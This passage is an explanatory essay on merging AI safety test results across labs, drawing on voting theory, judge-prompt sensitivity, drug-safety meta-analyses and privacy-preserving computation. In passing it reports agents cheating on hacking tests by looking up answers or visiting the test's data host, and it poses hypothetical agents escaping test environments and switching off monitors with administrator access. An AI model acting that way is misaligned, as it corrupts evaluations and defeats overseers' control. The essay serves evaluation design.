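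Williamson recommends **reporting the tied results joined by "or"** when they have equal expected utility. This preserves links between questions that a list of separate answers would lose. But in this example the links come from the merging rule. Suppose a later test shows that the model is capable. Under Gmax, the assessor would infer that its safeguards are broken and the model is unsafe. Under Gmin, the assessor would infer that they are sound and the model is safe. The test didn't examine the safeguards, so neither inference is justified without separate evidence that the two questions are connected. This remedy also leaves the decision to whoever receives the report.

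The assessor could act on the worst tied result. This gives up equal treatment of "safe" and "unsafe", which is reasonable when a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, but it ignores how likely the worst result is. If two labs disagree about ten facts, the sum rule ties all 1,024 combinations. Suppose the model is dangerous only if all ten facts turn out badly, and each independently has a 50% chance of doing so. The probability of danger is then about 0.1%, but the assessor would still have to call the model unsafe. With two or three disputed facts, the probability is 25% or 12.5%, so acting on the worst result agrees with the 11% threshold. With four, the probability is about 6%, and it no longer agrees. Any lab that can create a tie, including a competitor, could also block a model by disputing a single finding.

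**Fixing a priority order.** Under the sum rule, an assessor who always follows the same lab gets "safe", because each lab's own report leads to that verdict. Under Gmax, following one lab doesn't break the tie, because both tied states differ from that lab's report on one fact. The assessor could instead give each lab priority on a different question. Following Lab A on capability and Lab B on safeguards gives "unsafe", while the reverse gives "safe". The first choice is easy to defend if Lab A specialises in dangerous abilities and Lab B in breaking safeguards, and hard to defend otherwise. The order can decide the verdict, so whoever writes it should do so before any results arrive. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) reports that two common tie-breakers, a fixed order of options and a fixed voter whose choice prevails, are far from the best at preserving equal treatment.

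Feys points out that drawing lots restores equal treatment on average, because no option or player has an advantage before the draw. That suits a chess tournament, where someone has to win and the tied players are equally deserving. For a safety verdict, it ignores what the assessor knows about how bad each error would be. With the utilities from the earlier table, where a missed breach scores −50, and a 25% probability that the model is unsafe, judging it unsafe has an expected utility of −1.75 and judging it safe has −10.25. Drawing one of the four states at random averages about −8.1, because three of the four clear the model. The assessor also keeps some discretion, since drawing between the two verdicts instead of the four states would double the chance of "unsafe" to 50%.

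**A further test can separate the tied results.** Labs A and B disagree about facts, so new evidence can show which of them is right. An extra contest in sport may not help in this way. After a 2010 Wimbledon match ended 70–68 in the final set, the organisers introduced a short playoff at 12–12. Feys argues that this only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere, because the playoff is a separate contest and the earlier play doesn't determine who wins it. A further safety test is more useful because it examines the same model the labs disagreed about.

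Suppose a new test of capability is right 90% of the time, and the probability that the safeguards fail stays at 50%. If the test shows that the model is incapable, the probability that the model is unsafe drops from 25% to 5%, and the assessor can clear it at the 11% threshold. If the test shows that the model is capable, the probability rises to 45%. With a 54% threshold, neither result would change the verdict, so the test would be worth running only if a test of the safeguards could follow. If that second test were also right 90% of the time and both results were bad, the probability would rise to 81%.

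New tests take time and money, and whoever designs them decides which question is re-examined. The assessor also needs a temporary verdict while the tests run. At 25%, that verdict should be "unsafe", because a missed breach is far worse than a false alarm. Comparing the labs' transcripts first may take less of both than a new test, and it may show that Lab B called the model incapable only because one of the model's tools wasn't working.

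### A harmless tie between scales

Statistical methods also produce ties, some of which don't matter. In the item-response model described earlier, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. So does multiplying every ability and difficulty by 10 and dividing every task's slope (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones) by 10. Infinitely many sets of numbers therefore fit the results equally well.

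*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* removes this freedom by setting the difficulty of one test, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The choice is arbitrary but harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because every version of the scale gives the same order of models and the same predicted scores. It would cause trouble only if someone applied a limit set on one scale to another without converting it.

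The choice of which tests to include is different because it can change the results. The Rosetta Stone paper reports this sensitivity in its own results, so it repeats the analysis with random selections of tests, and with tests that labs do or don't optimise their models for. An assessor can check whether a choice changes any conclusion. If it doesn't, picking one version for convenience is fine.

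### Twelve answers from one judge

Conclusions often change with analysts' choices, such as which outliers to remove and which statistical model to use, and several combinations of choices may be equally defensible. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes multiverse analysis, which runs a set of defensible combinations to see whether a finding holds across them.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, did something similar for a safety test. Zhang collected six older models' replies to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test, and had Claude Sonnet 4-6 grade every reply under 12 different sets of instructions. All 12 defined harm the same way, but they differed in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim separately or the reply as a whole, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each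 of the four combinations.

Because Zhang published all 12 results for each model, a reader can apply any limit to them. The last column uses an invented limit of 10%:

| Model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Sets of instructions that put it over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 12 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 10 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 9 of 12 |
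| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0 of 12 |

Reporting only what all 12 share would settle the verdict for three of the six models. Acting on the worst result would put four over the limit. A tester who uses a single set of instructions in effect breaks the tie without telling anyone, and the verdict for Kimi K2.5 would depend entirely on which set they happened to write.

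Small changes in the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for most of the effect. DeepSeek V3's harm rate rose from 13.3% to 33.3% between two versions with the same structure. Among other differences, one called the judge an "expert in AI safety assessment" and the other a "seasoned content safety specialist". The ranking of the models also changed. GLM-5 had a higher harm rate than Claude Sonnet 4-6 under some instructions and a lower one under others, although DeepSeek V3 was almost always the worst and MiniMax M2 usually the best.

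The overall figures overstate the problem for the most serious dangers. Requests to reproduce copyrighted material made up a quarter of the test, and their harm rate varied by up to 39.6 percentage points. The largest difference was 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 points for cybercrime. Even these smaller differences could matter if the limit were as low as 0.5%.

The counts in the last column aren't probabilities. Nine sets of instructions out of 12 don't make it 75% likely that Claude Sonnet 4-6 is over the limit, because Zhang didn't draw the 12 at random from all reasonable instructions, and the four sets that used the third wording tended to be strict together. The count also depends on who draws up the list, so a developer could dilute a bad result by adding lenient analyses. *Agentic Path Maps* warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can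 hide a real effect, and that a researcher could use AI tools to generate many analyses and pick the most convenient.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that even when researchers fix in advance exactly which quantity they want to estimate, there are too many defensible analyses for people to review them all. It also finds that how the task is framed steers the conclusions AI analysts reach. Labs can't avoid choosing among analyses by agreeing to use the best model as a grader, either. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applied multiverse analysis to published social science, found that switching language models could change the estimates, that it was hard to justify beforehand which model to prefer, and that larger models didn't perform better. The labs should therefore agree on the list of analyses before they see any results, as they should with the list of facts for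 a merging rule.

Equally defensible instructions also need not be equally accurate. Zhang stresses that the study shows how much the 12 sets disagree but not which is right, and that people would have to grade the disputed replies to find out. This is the statistical version of running a test that separates the tied results. It need not take much grading, because people can skip the replies on which all 12 sets agree unless they suspect a mistake that all 12 share.

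## What did medicine find when it went back to the raw records?

AI testers have rarely regraded one another's records, but medical researchers did so on two disputed questions of drug safety: whether antidepressants make some children suicidal, and whether a diabetes drug causes heart attacks. In both cases the harm was rare, drug companies had run most of the trials, and researchers had reason to doubt the companies' counts.

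### Relabelling 427 events

In 2003 GlaxoSmithKline gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from trials of its antidepressant paroxetine in children. Those on the drug had more "emotional lability" than those on a placebo. When the FDA asked what this meant, it learned that many of the cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It then asked other makers of antidepressants to search their trials for suicidal events, but the companies had no common definition of one, and one company had recorded a patient slapping herself in the face as a suicide attempt.

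The FDA therefore had specialists led by Kelly Posner at Columbia University relabel the events. The companies supplied a written account of each suspicious event, and of accidental injuries and overdoses in case some had been deliberate. The accounts left out the company's label and whether the patient had received the drug or a placebo. Three of nine experts read each account and put it in a category such as suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts, self-injury with no wish to die, or accident.

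Posner and colleagues published the results in 2007. Among 427 events, the experts found 26 possibly suicidal ones that the companies had missed, and rejected 12 that the companies had counted. They also counted half as many suicide attempts as the companies had, so the companies had overstated how serious some events were.

Because the experts didn't know which treatment each patient had received, they couldn't favour one group, though they could still make mistakes. Suppose that 4% of patients on a drug and 2% on a placebo have a suicidal event, and that the experts wrongly record one for 2% of the remaining patients in each group. The apparent rates are then 5.9% and 4.0%, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. Such errors can make a real effect look smaller, but they don't systematically produce a false one.

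Hammad, Laughren and Racoosin (2006), in *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*, used the new labels to pool 24 trials with 4,582 patients. For each trial, they calculated a risk ratio by dividing the rate of suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the drug by the rate on the placebo. They then took a weighted average of the ratios, leaving out four trials that had no events. The other 20 gave a risk ratio of 1.95, with a 95% interval from 1.28 to 2.98. About 4% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, against 2% on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide.

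Only one of the 20 trials had found a statistically significant increase by itself, so a vote count would have been 19 to 1 in the drugs' favor. That trial was also the only one funded publicly rather than by a company, but its interval, from 1.02 to 20.92, is much too wide to show that the sponsor made a difference.

The relabelling probably didn't change the overall answer much. *Effects of somatic treatments on suicidal ideation and completed suicides* describes several other meta-analyses (statistical poolings of separate studies) that defined suicidal events differently. One, covering 22 trials submitted to European regulators, found an odds ratio of 1.67 for children with depression. An odds ratio compares odds instead of rates, and is close to the risk ratio when events are rare. Another, covering 19 trials, found a risk ratio of 1.58. Hammad and colleagues' figure for depressed children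 on SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant, was 1.66. These analyses must share many trials, so they aren't independent confirmation, but the increase doesn't seem to depend on one set of labels.

Relabelling also caused a delay. By February 2004 an FDA analyst, Andrew Mosholder, had already concluded from the companies' labels that the drugs increased the risk. The agency's managers considered those labels too unreliable and waited for the experts' labels. The FDA ordered its strongest type of warning that October. The relabelling led to the same conclusion but made it more credible.

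Even the relabelled events included only what someone had noticed and written down. Hammad and colleagues also checked the item on suicidal thoughts in the depression scales that trial staff completed at regular visits, and found no increase. The drugs may therefore have made some patients more likely to mention such thoughts, though this wouldn't easily explain an increase in suicidal behaviour.

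### More heart attacks, but a similar ratio

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that GSK sold as Avandia. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled summaries of 42 trials and found that patients on the drug had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of this class of drugs, gives the 95% interval for the odds ratio as 1.03 to 1.98, which only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. European regulators suspended rosiglitazone in 2010. The FDA restricted it, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after an analysis of one large trial found it no riskier for the heart than other diabetes drugs.

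Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, used individual patient data (the records of each participant) that GSK had begun to share with outside researchers. For 29 trials, they could compare these records with the summaries that earlier meta-analyses had used. The records showed more heart attacks than the summaries did in 26 of the 29 trials, and fewer deaths from cardiovascular causes in five.

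A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. The researchers identified heart attacks from lists of coded medical terms, whereas the antidepressant experts read full case narratives, and they acknowledge that they may have misclassified some events. The extra heart attacks made little difference to the comparison between groups. When Wallach and colleagues analysed the same trials from the records and from the summaries, the results were broadly consistent. If a fuller count raises the rates in both groups by about the same proportion, the ratio between them stays about the same.

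The choice of trials and formula mattered more:

| Evidence on heart attacks | Method | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 42 trials (2007) | Peto, a formula for rare events | 1.43 | 1.03 to 1.98 |
| Patient records from 33 trials | Peto | 1.30 | 1.02 to 1.67 |
| Patient records from 33 trials | Hierarchical model | 1.17 | 0.92 to 1.51 |
| Patient records, plus summaries of 103 other trials | Hierarchical model | 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.35 |
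| Patient records from 33 trials | Add up all the patients | 0.87 | 0.69 to 1.10 |

The last row, calculated here from the paper's totals, is misleading. It makes rosiglitazone look slightly protective, with 147 heart attacks among 11,837 patients on the drug and 133 among 9,319 other patients. This happens because many trials had groups of very unequal size, and the trials with a larger share of patients on rosiglitazone tended to have fewer heart attacks overall. This is Simpson's paradox again, and the other rows avoid it by comparing patients within each trial.

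Switching between two accepted formulas on the same records moved the odds ratio from 1.30 to 1.17 and changed whether the interval included 1. Adding 103 trials moved the ratio less, from 1.17 to 1.09. Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009), in *Rosiglitazone*, had already warned that results can vary substantially with the choice of formula when events are rare.

In 76 of the 136 trials, neither group had any recorded heart attacks. If only one group has any, the odds ratio is zero or infinite, so analysts often add 0.5 to every count. Suppose a trial's only heart attack occurs among 400 patients on the drug, and the other group has 100 patients. Adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.75, as if the drug had prevented heart attacks, while a correction that allows for the sizes of the groups gives 2.3. Across the rosiglitazone trials, such differences largely cancelled out, and the hierarchical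 model gave 1.17 with one correction and 1.18 with the other.

The 103 trials without patient records included more than half of the patients but only 83 of the 363 heart attacks. Their heart attack rate was about a quarter of the rate in the other trials, although they typically lasted about as long. They may have enrolled healthier patients, especially after the 2007 warning, or their summaries may have left out some heart attacks, but we can't tell which from the summaries alone.

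Patient records can be incomplete too, even though they are the rawest data. A correction to the paper, also titled *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2021), reports that deaths in the shared records of four trials didn't match other reports. For one of them, ADOPT, the records showed 5 deaths and the study report showed 96. The correction didn't meaningfully change the paper's conclusions.

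The patient records were most useful for studying heart failure, which publications reported too poorly for Wallach and colleagues to include in the larger analysis. The records showed 54% higher odds of heart failure on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.54, interval 1.14 to 2.09). An earlier meta-analysis had found an increase of nearly 70%.

The dispute also led the FDA to shift the burden of proof to drugmakers. Its 2008 guidance required the maker of a new diabetes drug to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drug's cardiovascular risk ratio was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could require more trials after approval. A rule like this stops a small study with an uncertain result from counting in a drug's favour, the way such results counted in favour of the model tested by Labs A, B and C.

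### How often patient records and summaries agree

Tierney, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, took 18 cancer reviews that had used patient records and repeated each with the best published summaries available at the time. They compared hazard ratios, which measure how fast patients die under one treatment relative to another. The ratios from summaries were 3% lower on average than those from patient records, which made new treatments look slightly better. For a single review, they could be anywhere from about 14% lower to 10% higher, and for a single trial, from 33% lower to 36% higher.

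The summaries also gave standard errors about 30% larger than the patient records did, and missing deaths can explain nearly all of the difference. In survival studies, the standard error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of deaths. The summaries covered between 37% and 87% of the deaths in the patient records, depending on the review, and this alone would make the standard errors about 29% larger on average. The small remaining difference fits Lin and Zeng's theorem that good summaries lose little precision.

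The cancer researchers obtained patient records for 82% of the 238 trials, but usable published results for only 53%. Some trials had never been published, and many publications didn't report survival in a usable form. For most rosiglitazone trials, by contrast, only summaries were available. The cancer reviews sought records for every eligible trial, published or not, while Wallach and colleagues requested them only through GSK's sharing platform. Which approach misses more trials therefore depends largely on who is willing to share records.

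Tierney and colleagues found that summaries were most reliable when they covered many deaths and a large share of the total. Even then, the hazard ratio could differ by 5% to 10% from the one based on patient records. They therefore suggest that patient records are most worth collecting when the result is close to the point where a decision would change. For example, a treatment almost certainly works if the summaries show a 25% reduction in the death rate, but a reduction of 10% to 20% might turn out too small to matter.

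These findings probably understate the value of patient records for safety questions. Death is hard to mislabel, so the comparison mostly measured the effect of missing trials, patients and follow-up. It couldn't show what happens when companies disagree about what counts as an event.

Collecting patient records is slow and difficult. Lyman and Kuderer (2005), in *The strengths and limitations of meta-analyses based on aggregate data*, report that most published cancer meta-analyses used summaries. They say the suggested reasons include the years of work and broad international cooperation that patient records require. Wallach and colleagues published in February 2020, almost three years after they first searched a trial registry in May 2017. Even detailed company reports can be hard to get and slow to read. To study side effects of the weight-loss pill orlistat, Schroll, Penninga and Gøtzsche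 (2016), in *Assessment of Adverse Events in Protocols, Clinical Study Reports, and Published Papers*, used a freedom of information request to get 8,716 pages of reports on seven trials.

### Which lessons apply to AI logs

Labs can label harmful behaviour as inconsistently as the drug companies labelled suicidal events. One lab may record "sabotage" where another records "tool error". Labs could copy the FDA's solution by giving independent graders a set of logs with the developer's name and the original grade removed. Like the FDA, they should include runs nobody flagged as harmful, since otherwise the graders could only lower the count. Hiding which model produced a log may be harder than hiding which drug a patient took, because a grader might recognise the model's writing style.

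When events are rare, each label matters. In the earlier example, 6 harmful actions in 400 runs counted as a breach of the 0.5% limit and 5 did not, so regrading a single run could reverse a lab's verdict.

AI developers, like drug companies, often run the tests, keep the records and decide what to share. The missing deaths in the ADOPT records suggest that an assessor who receives logs should also ask for the developer's own totals and check that the logs match them.

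Random assignment is a more important difference. It gave the antidepressant trials similar groups of patients, and because the labelling was blinded, errors affected both groups alike. A lab that compares a model's harm rate with a fixed limit has no second group, so a grader's false flags can push a safe model over the limit. Accurate labels matter even more for this kind of verdict than they did for the antidepressant result. A lab that wants to compare two versions of a model, such as one with safeguards and one without, can run both on identical tasks.

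Rosiglitazone was also the same molecule throughout two decades of trials, whereas an AI developer can change a model's training, safeguards or instructions without changing its name, and logs from one version may be a poor guide to the next. A review that took as long as the rosiglitazone study might describe a model that nobody uses any more. But language models can regrade thousands of logs quickly, and testers can repeat a suspicious run as long as the developer keeps the old version available. The antidepressant experts had only written accounts of the 427 events and couldn't repeat any of them.

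## Can evidence be combined without handing over the logs?

Outside researchers could recheck the rosiglitazone trials only because GSK agreed to share patient records. AI developers have at least as many reasons as GSK had to refuse to share their logs.

A test log can expose trade secrets, such as the instructions and tools a developer has built around its model. Logs from real use also contain users' private conversations. If a model succeeded at a cyberattack or helped to design a pathogen, others may be able to use its log to do the same. A record of serious harm could help someone suing the developer. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists trade secrets, liability and private lawsuits among the risks for companies that agree to slow development together, and sharing logs would raise similar concerns.

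Testers also have something to keep secret, because logs contain the test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) cites evidence that such leaks inflate scores, and do so more for larger models. A model can also cheat without having trained on the questions. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found answers to hacking exercises on blogs, and others that went to the website hosting the test's data.

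A tester could keep its questions from the developer by asking for a copy of the model, but developers guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that weights are expensive to produce and that a thief could misuse them or pass them to a hostile state.

### What competition law allows

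Developers also worry that sharing information with rivals is illegal. US law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that labs could probably test one another's models and share incident reports without violating antitrust law. The risk is greater if they exchange prices, customer data or planned release dates. Even access to an unreleased model could let a rival infer some of this information.

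The antitrust risk also depends on what the labs agree to do with the result. Felstead discusses a proposal in which one auditor tests every developer's models, and all the developers pause some of their work if any model fails. A court could see this as an agreement to limit output, because one company's failed test would hold back its competitors. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. The risk would be lower if they published a merged verdict and each decided separately how to respond.

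Labs can reduce the risk further by sharing older data, combining it, and having an intermediary handle it. Danks, O’Toole and Stephen (2026), in *Revisiting Information Sharing in the Wake of Agri Stats and RealPage*, trace how US regulators have treated these precautions. From 1996, the regulators generally accepted exchanges of prices or wages that met all of these conditions:

- A third party managed the exchange.
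- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed, none of them supplied more than 25% of any figure, and nobody could identify an individual company's data.

The regulators withdrew this guidance in 2023. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) reports a Justice Department official's argument that intermediaries can sometimes make collusion easier, and that fast algorithms can blur the difference between old and current data. The department then sued Agri Stats, an intermediary that collected weekly figures from meat processors. It alleged that the processors could identify one another in supposedly anonymous reports. Under a 2026 settlement, each figure must combine data from at least three companies, with no more than 70% from any one company. The data must be at least 45 days old, or 90 days if they reflect production decisions.

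Those rules were written for prices, wages and output, which are much more useful for collusion than a harm rate. They would also fit AI safety badly. Five contributors may be hard to find because only a few companies develop the most capable models, and a developer may have replaced a model before its results are three months old.

Some in the industry want Congress to change the law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* describes a proposal by two senators that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted data theft by Chinese companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. But OpenAI's policy chief said the company's safety talks with Anthropic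 and Google DeepMind didn't need an exemption.

Competition officials are mostly sceptical of an exemption too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the head of the Federal Trade Commission comparing the idea to "moat-digging", meaning it would protect big companies from competitors. The Justice Department's competition chief offered to meet any lab with a concern, but Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported in September 2026 that none had asked. Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, although many wanted official guidance.

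Labs can already ask the Justice Department whether it intends to sue over a planned collaboration. Felstead notes that a favourable answer doesn't bind the department or stop private lawsuits. A 1993 law adds some protection. It requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Competition law therefore seems a weak excuse for refusing to pool harm rates, though it is a good reason to remove release plans from any logs that rivals will read.

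### Choosing how much to reveal

Labs can combine evidence while revealing much less than their full logs. The table lists the main arrangements, roughly from most to least disclosure:

| Arrangement | What the labs merge | What stays hidden | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access to redacted logs | Logs with some passages removed | The removed passages | Whoever removes the passages, and the approved readers |
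| Trusted third party | Full logs | The logs, from everyone else | The third party's security, skill and independence |
| Analysis code sent to each lab | The results that the code returns | The logs | Each lab to run the code on all its logs |
| Shared likelihood functions | Curves showing how well each possible rate fits the data | The logs | Each lab's grading and statistical model |
| Encrypted computation | Encrypted results | Everything except the final answer | The encryption method, and the results each lab enters |
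| Sealed hardware | Logs, tests or models inside a protected computer | Everything except the agreed output | The chip maker and the program running inside |

Labs that share redacted logs have to decide what an outside grader needs to see. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this depends on the question. A record of the agent's actions may be enough to show what it can do, but a grader who wants to know whether it cheated also needs its full instructions. A developer that removed those instructions to protect a trade secret could make cheating look like ordinary work. The grader should therefore choose which logs to read, and the developer should mark and explain every cut.

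A trusted third party can read every lab's logs and publish only the combined result, but updating that result can accidentally reveal one lab's data. Suppose the third party reports 14 harmful actions in 1,200 runs, then 16 in 1,600 after a fourth lab joins. Anyone can work out that the new lab saw 2 in 400. Waiting until several new labs have joined before updating the total would prevent this.

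Alternatively, the labs can keep their logs and run the analysis on them locally. *Double Blind Evals* mentions that the MedPerf platform tests medical AI this way, so patient data never leave the institution that holds them. For a simple harm rate, each lab's code only has to return a count. For more complicated statistical models, a coordinator can send out a trial value, and each lab returns two numbers that describe how the fit to its own data changes near that value. The coordinator adds these up, calculates a better value and repeats the process. If Labs A, B and C, with their 4, 5 and 5 harmful actions in 400 runs each, started from a trial rate of 1%, this method would give 1.18% after one round and 1.17% after two, which is the same rate as pooling the logs would give.

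Code can still extract secrets, for example by counting the runs that mention an unreleased product, so each lab should read the code before running it. Health agencies often guard against such leaks by withholding very small counts, but that would be a poor rule here because the assessor needs to know about small counts such as Lab A's 4 harmful actions.

### How two Higgs experiments shared their likelihoods

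Physicists have combined results by sharing likelihood functions, most famously for the Higgs boson. ATLAS and CMS are separate experiments at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, with their own detectors and teams. Each measured the boson's mass in two ways, from its decay into two photons and from its decay into four lighter particles called leptons. In 2015 they published a combined result:

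| Measurement | Mass in GeV | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, two photons | 126.02 | 0.51 |
| CMS, two photons | 124.70 | 0.34 |
| ATLAS, four leptons | 124.51 | 0.52 |
| CMS, four leptons | 125.59 | 0.45 |
| **Combined** | **125.09** | **0.24** |

A GeV, the unit in the table, is slightly more than the mass of a proton. To combine the measurements, the physicists needed more than the four estimates, because some sources of error affected several of them at once. A likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantities. In simplified form, the joint function is:

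*L*(*m*, *a*, *c*, *s*) = *L*_ATLAS(*m*, *a*, *s*) × *L*_CMS(*m*, *c*, *s*)

Here *m* is the mass, *a* and *c* are uncertainties specific to each detector, such as its calibration, and *s* stands for uncertainties that both experiments share, such as those in the underlying theory. The physicists find the values of *m*, *a*, *c* and *s* that together make the joint function largest, and take that value of *m* as the combined estimate. Because *s* appears in both parts, they count each shared uncertainty once, not as two independent errors.

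This made little difference to the estimated mass. A simple weighted average of the four estimates gives 125.11, with a standard error of 0.22. We would expect this from Lin and Zeng's theorem when there are plenty of data and most of the errors are separate.

A second combination, published in 2016, shows why merging the results was worthwhile. Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only if a result is at least five standard deviations from what they would expect without the effect, which chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. For the Higgs boson's decay into particles called taus, ATLAS had reached 4.4 standard deviations and CMS 3.4. Combining only their verdicts would have produced no discovery, since neither experiment could claim one alone, but the merged results reached 5.5. The joint analysis included roughly 4,200 uncertain quantities besides the ones the physicists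 wanted to measure.

AI labs that share a grader would have a similar reason to share likelihoods. Suppose 100 labs each do 400 runs and find an average harm rate of 1.17%, and the grader wrongly flags about 0.3% of runs, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The corrected rate is about 0.87%. An assessor who treated the grader's error as independent at each lab would calculate a standard error of 0.06 points. Because all the labs used the same grader, the correct standard error is about 0.21 points.

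Sharing a likelihood function keeps a lab's transcripts private, but for a simple test it reveals the result. Lab A's curve is proportional to *p*⁴(1 − *p*)³⁹⁶, where *p* is the harm rate, so anyone who has it can read off 4 harmful actions in 400 runs. ATLAS and CMS also had advantages that AI labs lack. They were measuring the same particle with well-studied detectors, and neither stood to lose sales if the result was unwelcome.

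### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Labs that want to hide even their counts can add them in encrypted form. One method, called secret sharing, needs only simple arithmetic. Each lab splits its count into three random-looking numbers that add up to the count once multiples of 1,000 are ignored. It keeps one number and sends one to each of the other labs. Each lab then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the sum:

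| Source of the count | Held by Lab A | Held by Lab B | Held by Lab C | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 612 | 85 | 307 | 4 |
| Lab B | 230 | 941 | 834 | 5 |
| Lab C | 77 | 508 | 420 | 5 |
| Announced sum, ignoring thousands | 919 | 534 | 561 | **14** |

The announced sums add up to 2,014, and dropping the thousands gives the total of 14 harmful actions. Lab A can work out that Labs B and C had 10 between them, but not how many each had. If Labs A and B shared their counts, they could subtract them from the total to find Lab C's. The method also doesn't protect against a lab entering a false count.

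Sealed hardware can do more complicated work, such as running a whole test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it works. The processor encrypts an area of memory so that not even the computer's operating system can read it. It then calculates a short code from the program loaded there, puts the code in a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report includes a new number supplied by whoever is checking it, so nobody can reuse an old report. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI safety tests. The software that runs the model can be public so that others can check it, while the weights stay secret.

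OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from AISI and Anthropic and described the trial in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. They used a set of biology questions to test an open-source model, which stood in for Anthropic's own.

A pilot in August 2026 used one of Google's proprietary Gemini models. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the evaluator couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that the prompts came from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI tests. Under the procedure in *Double Blind Evals*, the evaluator first writes its prompts and code using a mock version of the system. The real weights and prompts are then sent over encrypted connections to the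 sealed computer.

The pilot is good evidence that a developer and a tester can keep their secrets from each other. But it combined one company's model with outsiders' tests, and merging several labs' logs would be a further step. Google also owned both the model and the cloud it ran on, so the evaluators' protection depended on the hardware and its signed reports.

A signed report proves which program ran, but not that the test was any good. If only a score leaves the sealed computer, nobody will notice blank replies like Pythia's or faulty tasks like those in the airline test. The labs could have a grader inside the computer look for such problems, or let a few approved people read a sample of the logs. They should also check that the weights match those of the developer's public model.

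### When a lab gains by misreporting

Labs may also distort the evidence they contribute, and secrecy makes this harder to notice. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis showed in 2007 that many standard merging rules can reward such distortion, depending on what each lab wants and how definite its findings are.

Suppose three labs investigate how far an agent got in an attack. It may have tried to leave its test environment, succeeded, reached another network and copied files from it, and each step requires the one before. The possible answers therefore run from level 0, where it did none of these, to level 4, where it did all of them. Lab 1 believes level 2 and the other two believe level 4:

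| Merging rule | Lab 1 honestly reports level 2 | Lab 1 falsely reports level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gmax | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Sum | Level 4 | Level 4 |

Because Gmax picks a compromise, Lab 1 can get exactly the result it wants by exaggerating. Exaggerating doesn't help it under the sum rule. If Lab 1 moves its report *r* steps away from what it believes, the total for its true belief rises by *r* and no other total rises by more, so its true belief can't overtake any other answer. The same argument works for any set of facts, as long as the lab is sure of one complete answer and only cares whether the group adopts it.

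The sum rule loses this protection when a lab isn't sure of everything. Suppose server records show that a model did nothing wrong, only copied files, or copied files after using administrator access to switch off its monitor. Lab 1 found nothing wrong. Lab 2 found that the model switched off the monitor with administrator access but copied nothing. Lab 3 is certain that the model copied files but doesn't know about the rest. These are the sum rule's totals, where the lowest wins:

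| Possible state | Lab 3 is honest | Lab 3 claims that all three things happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | **3** | 5 |
| Copied files only | 4 | 6 |
| All three happened | 4 | **4** |

Lab 3 claims more certainty than it has, and so gets the group to accept that the model copied files. Lab 3 sincerely believes that the model did, so even a lab that wants the group to reach the truth may be tempted to overstate its findings.

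Yes-or-no verdicts have a similar problem. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that a voting rule is safe from this kind of manipulation only if it decides each question separately and extra support for an answer never counts against that answer. But their other theorem shows that deciding linked questions separately can lead to contradictions unless one lab decides everything. Premise voting avoids such contradictions, but labs can manipulate it, as described earlier.

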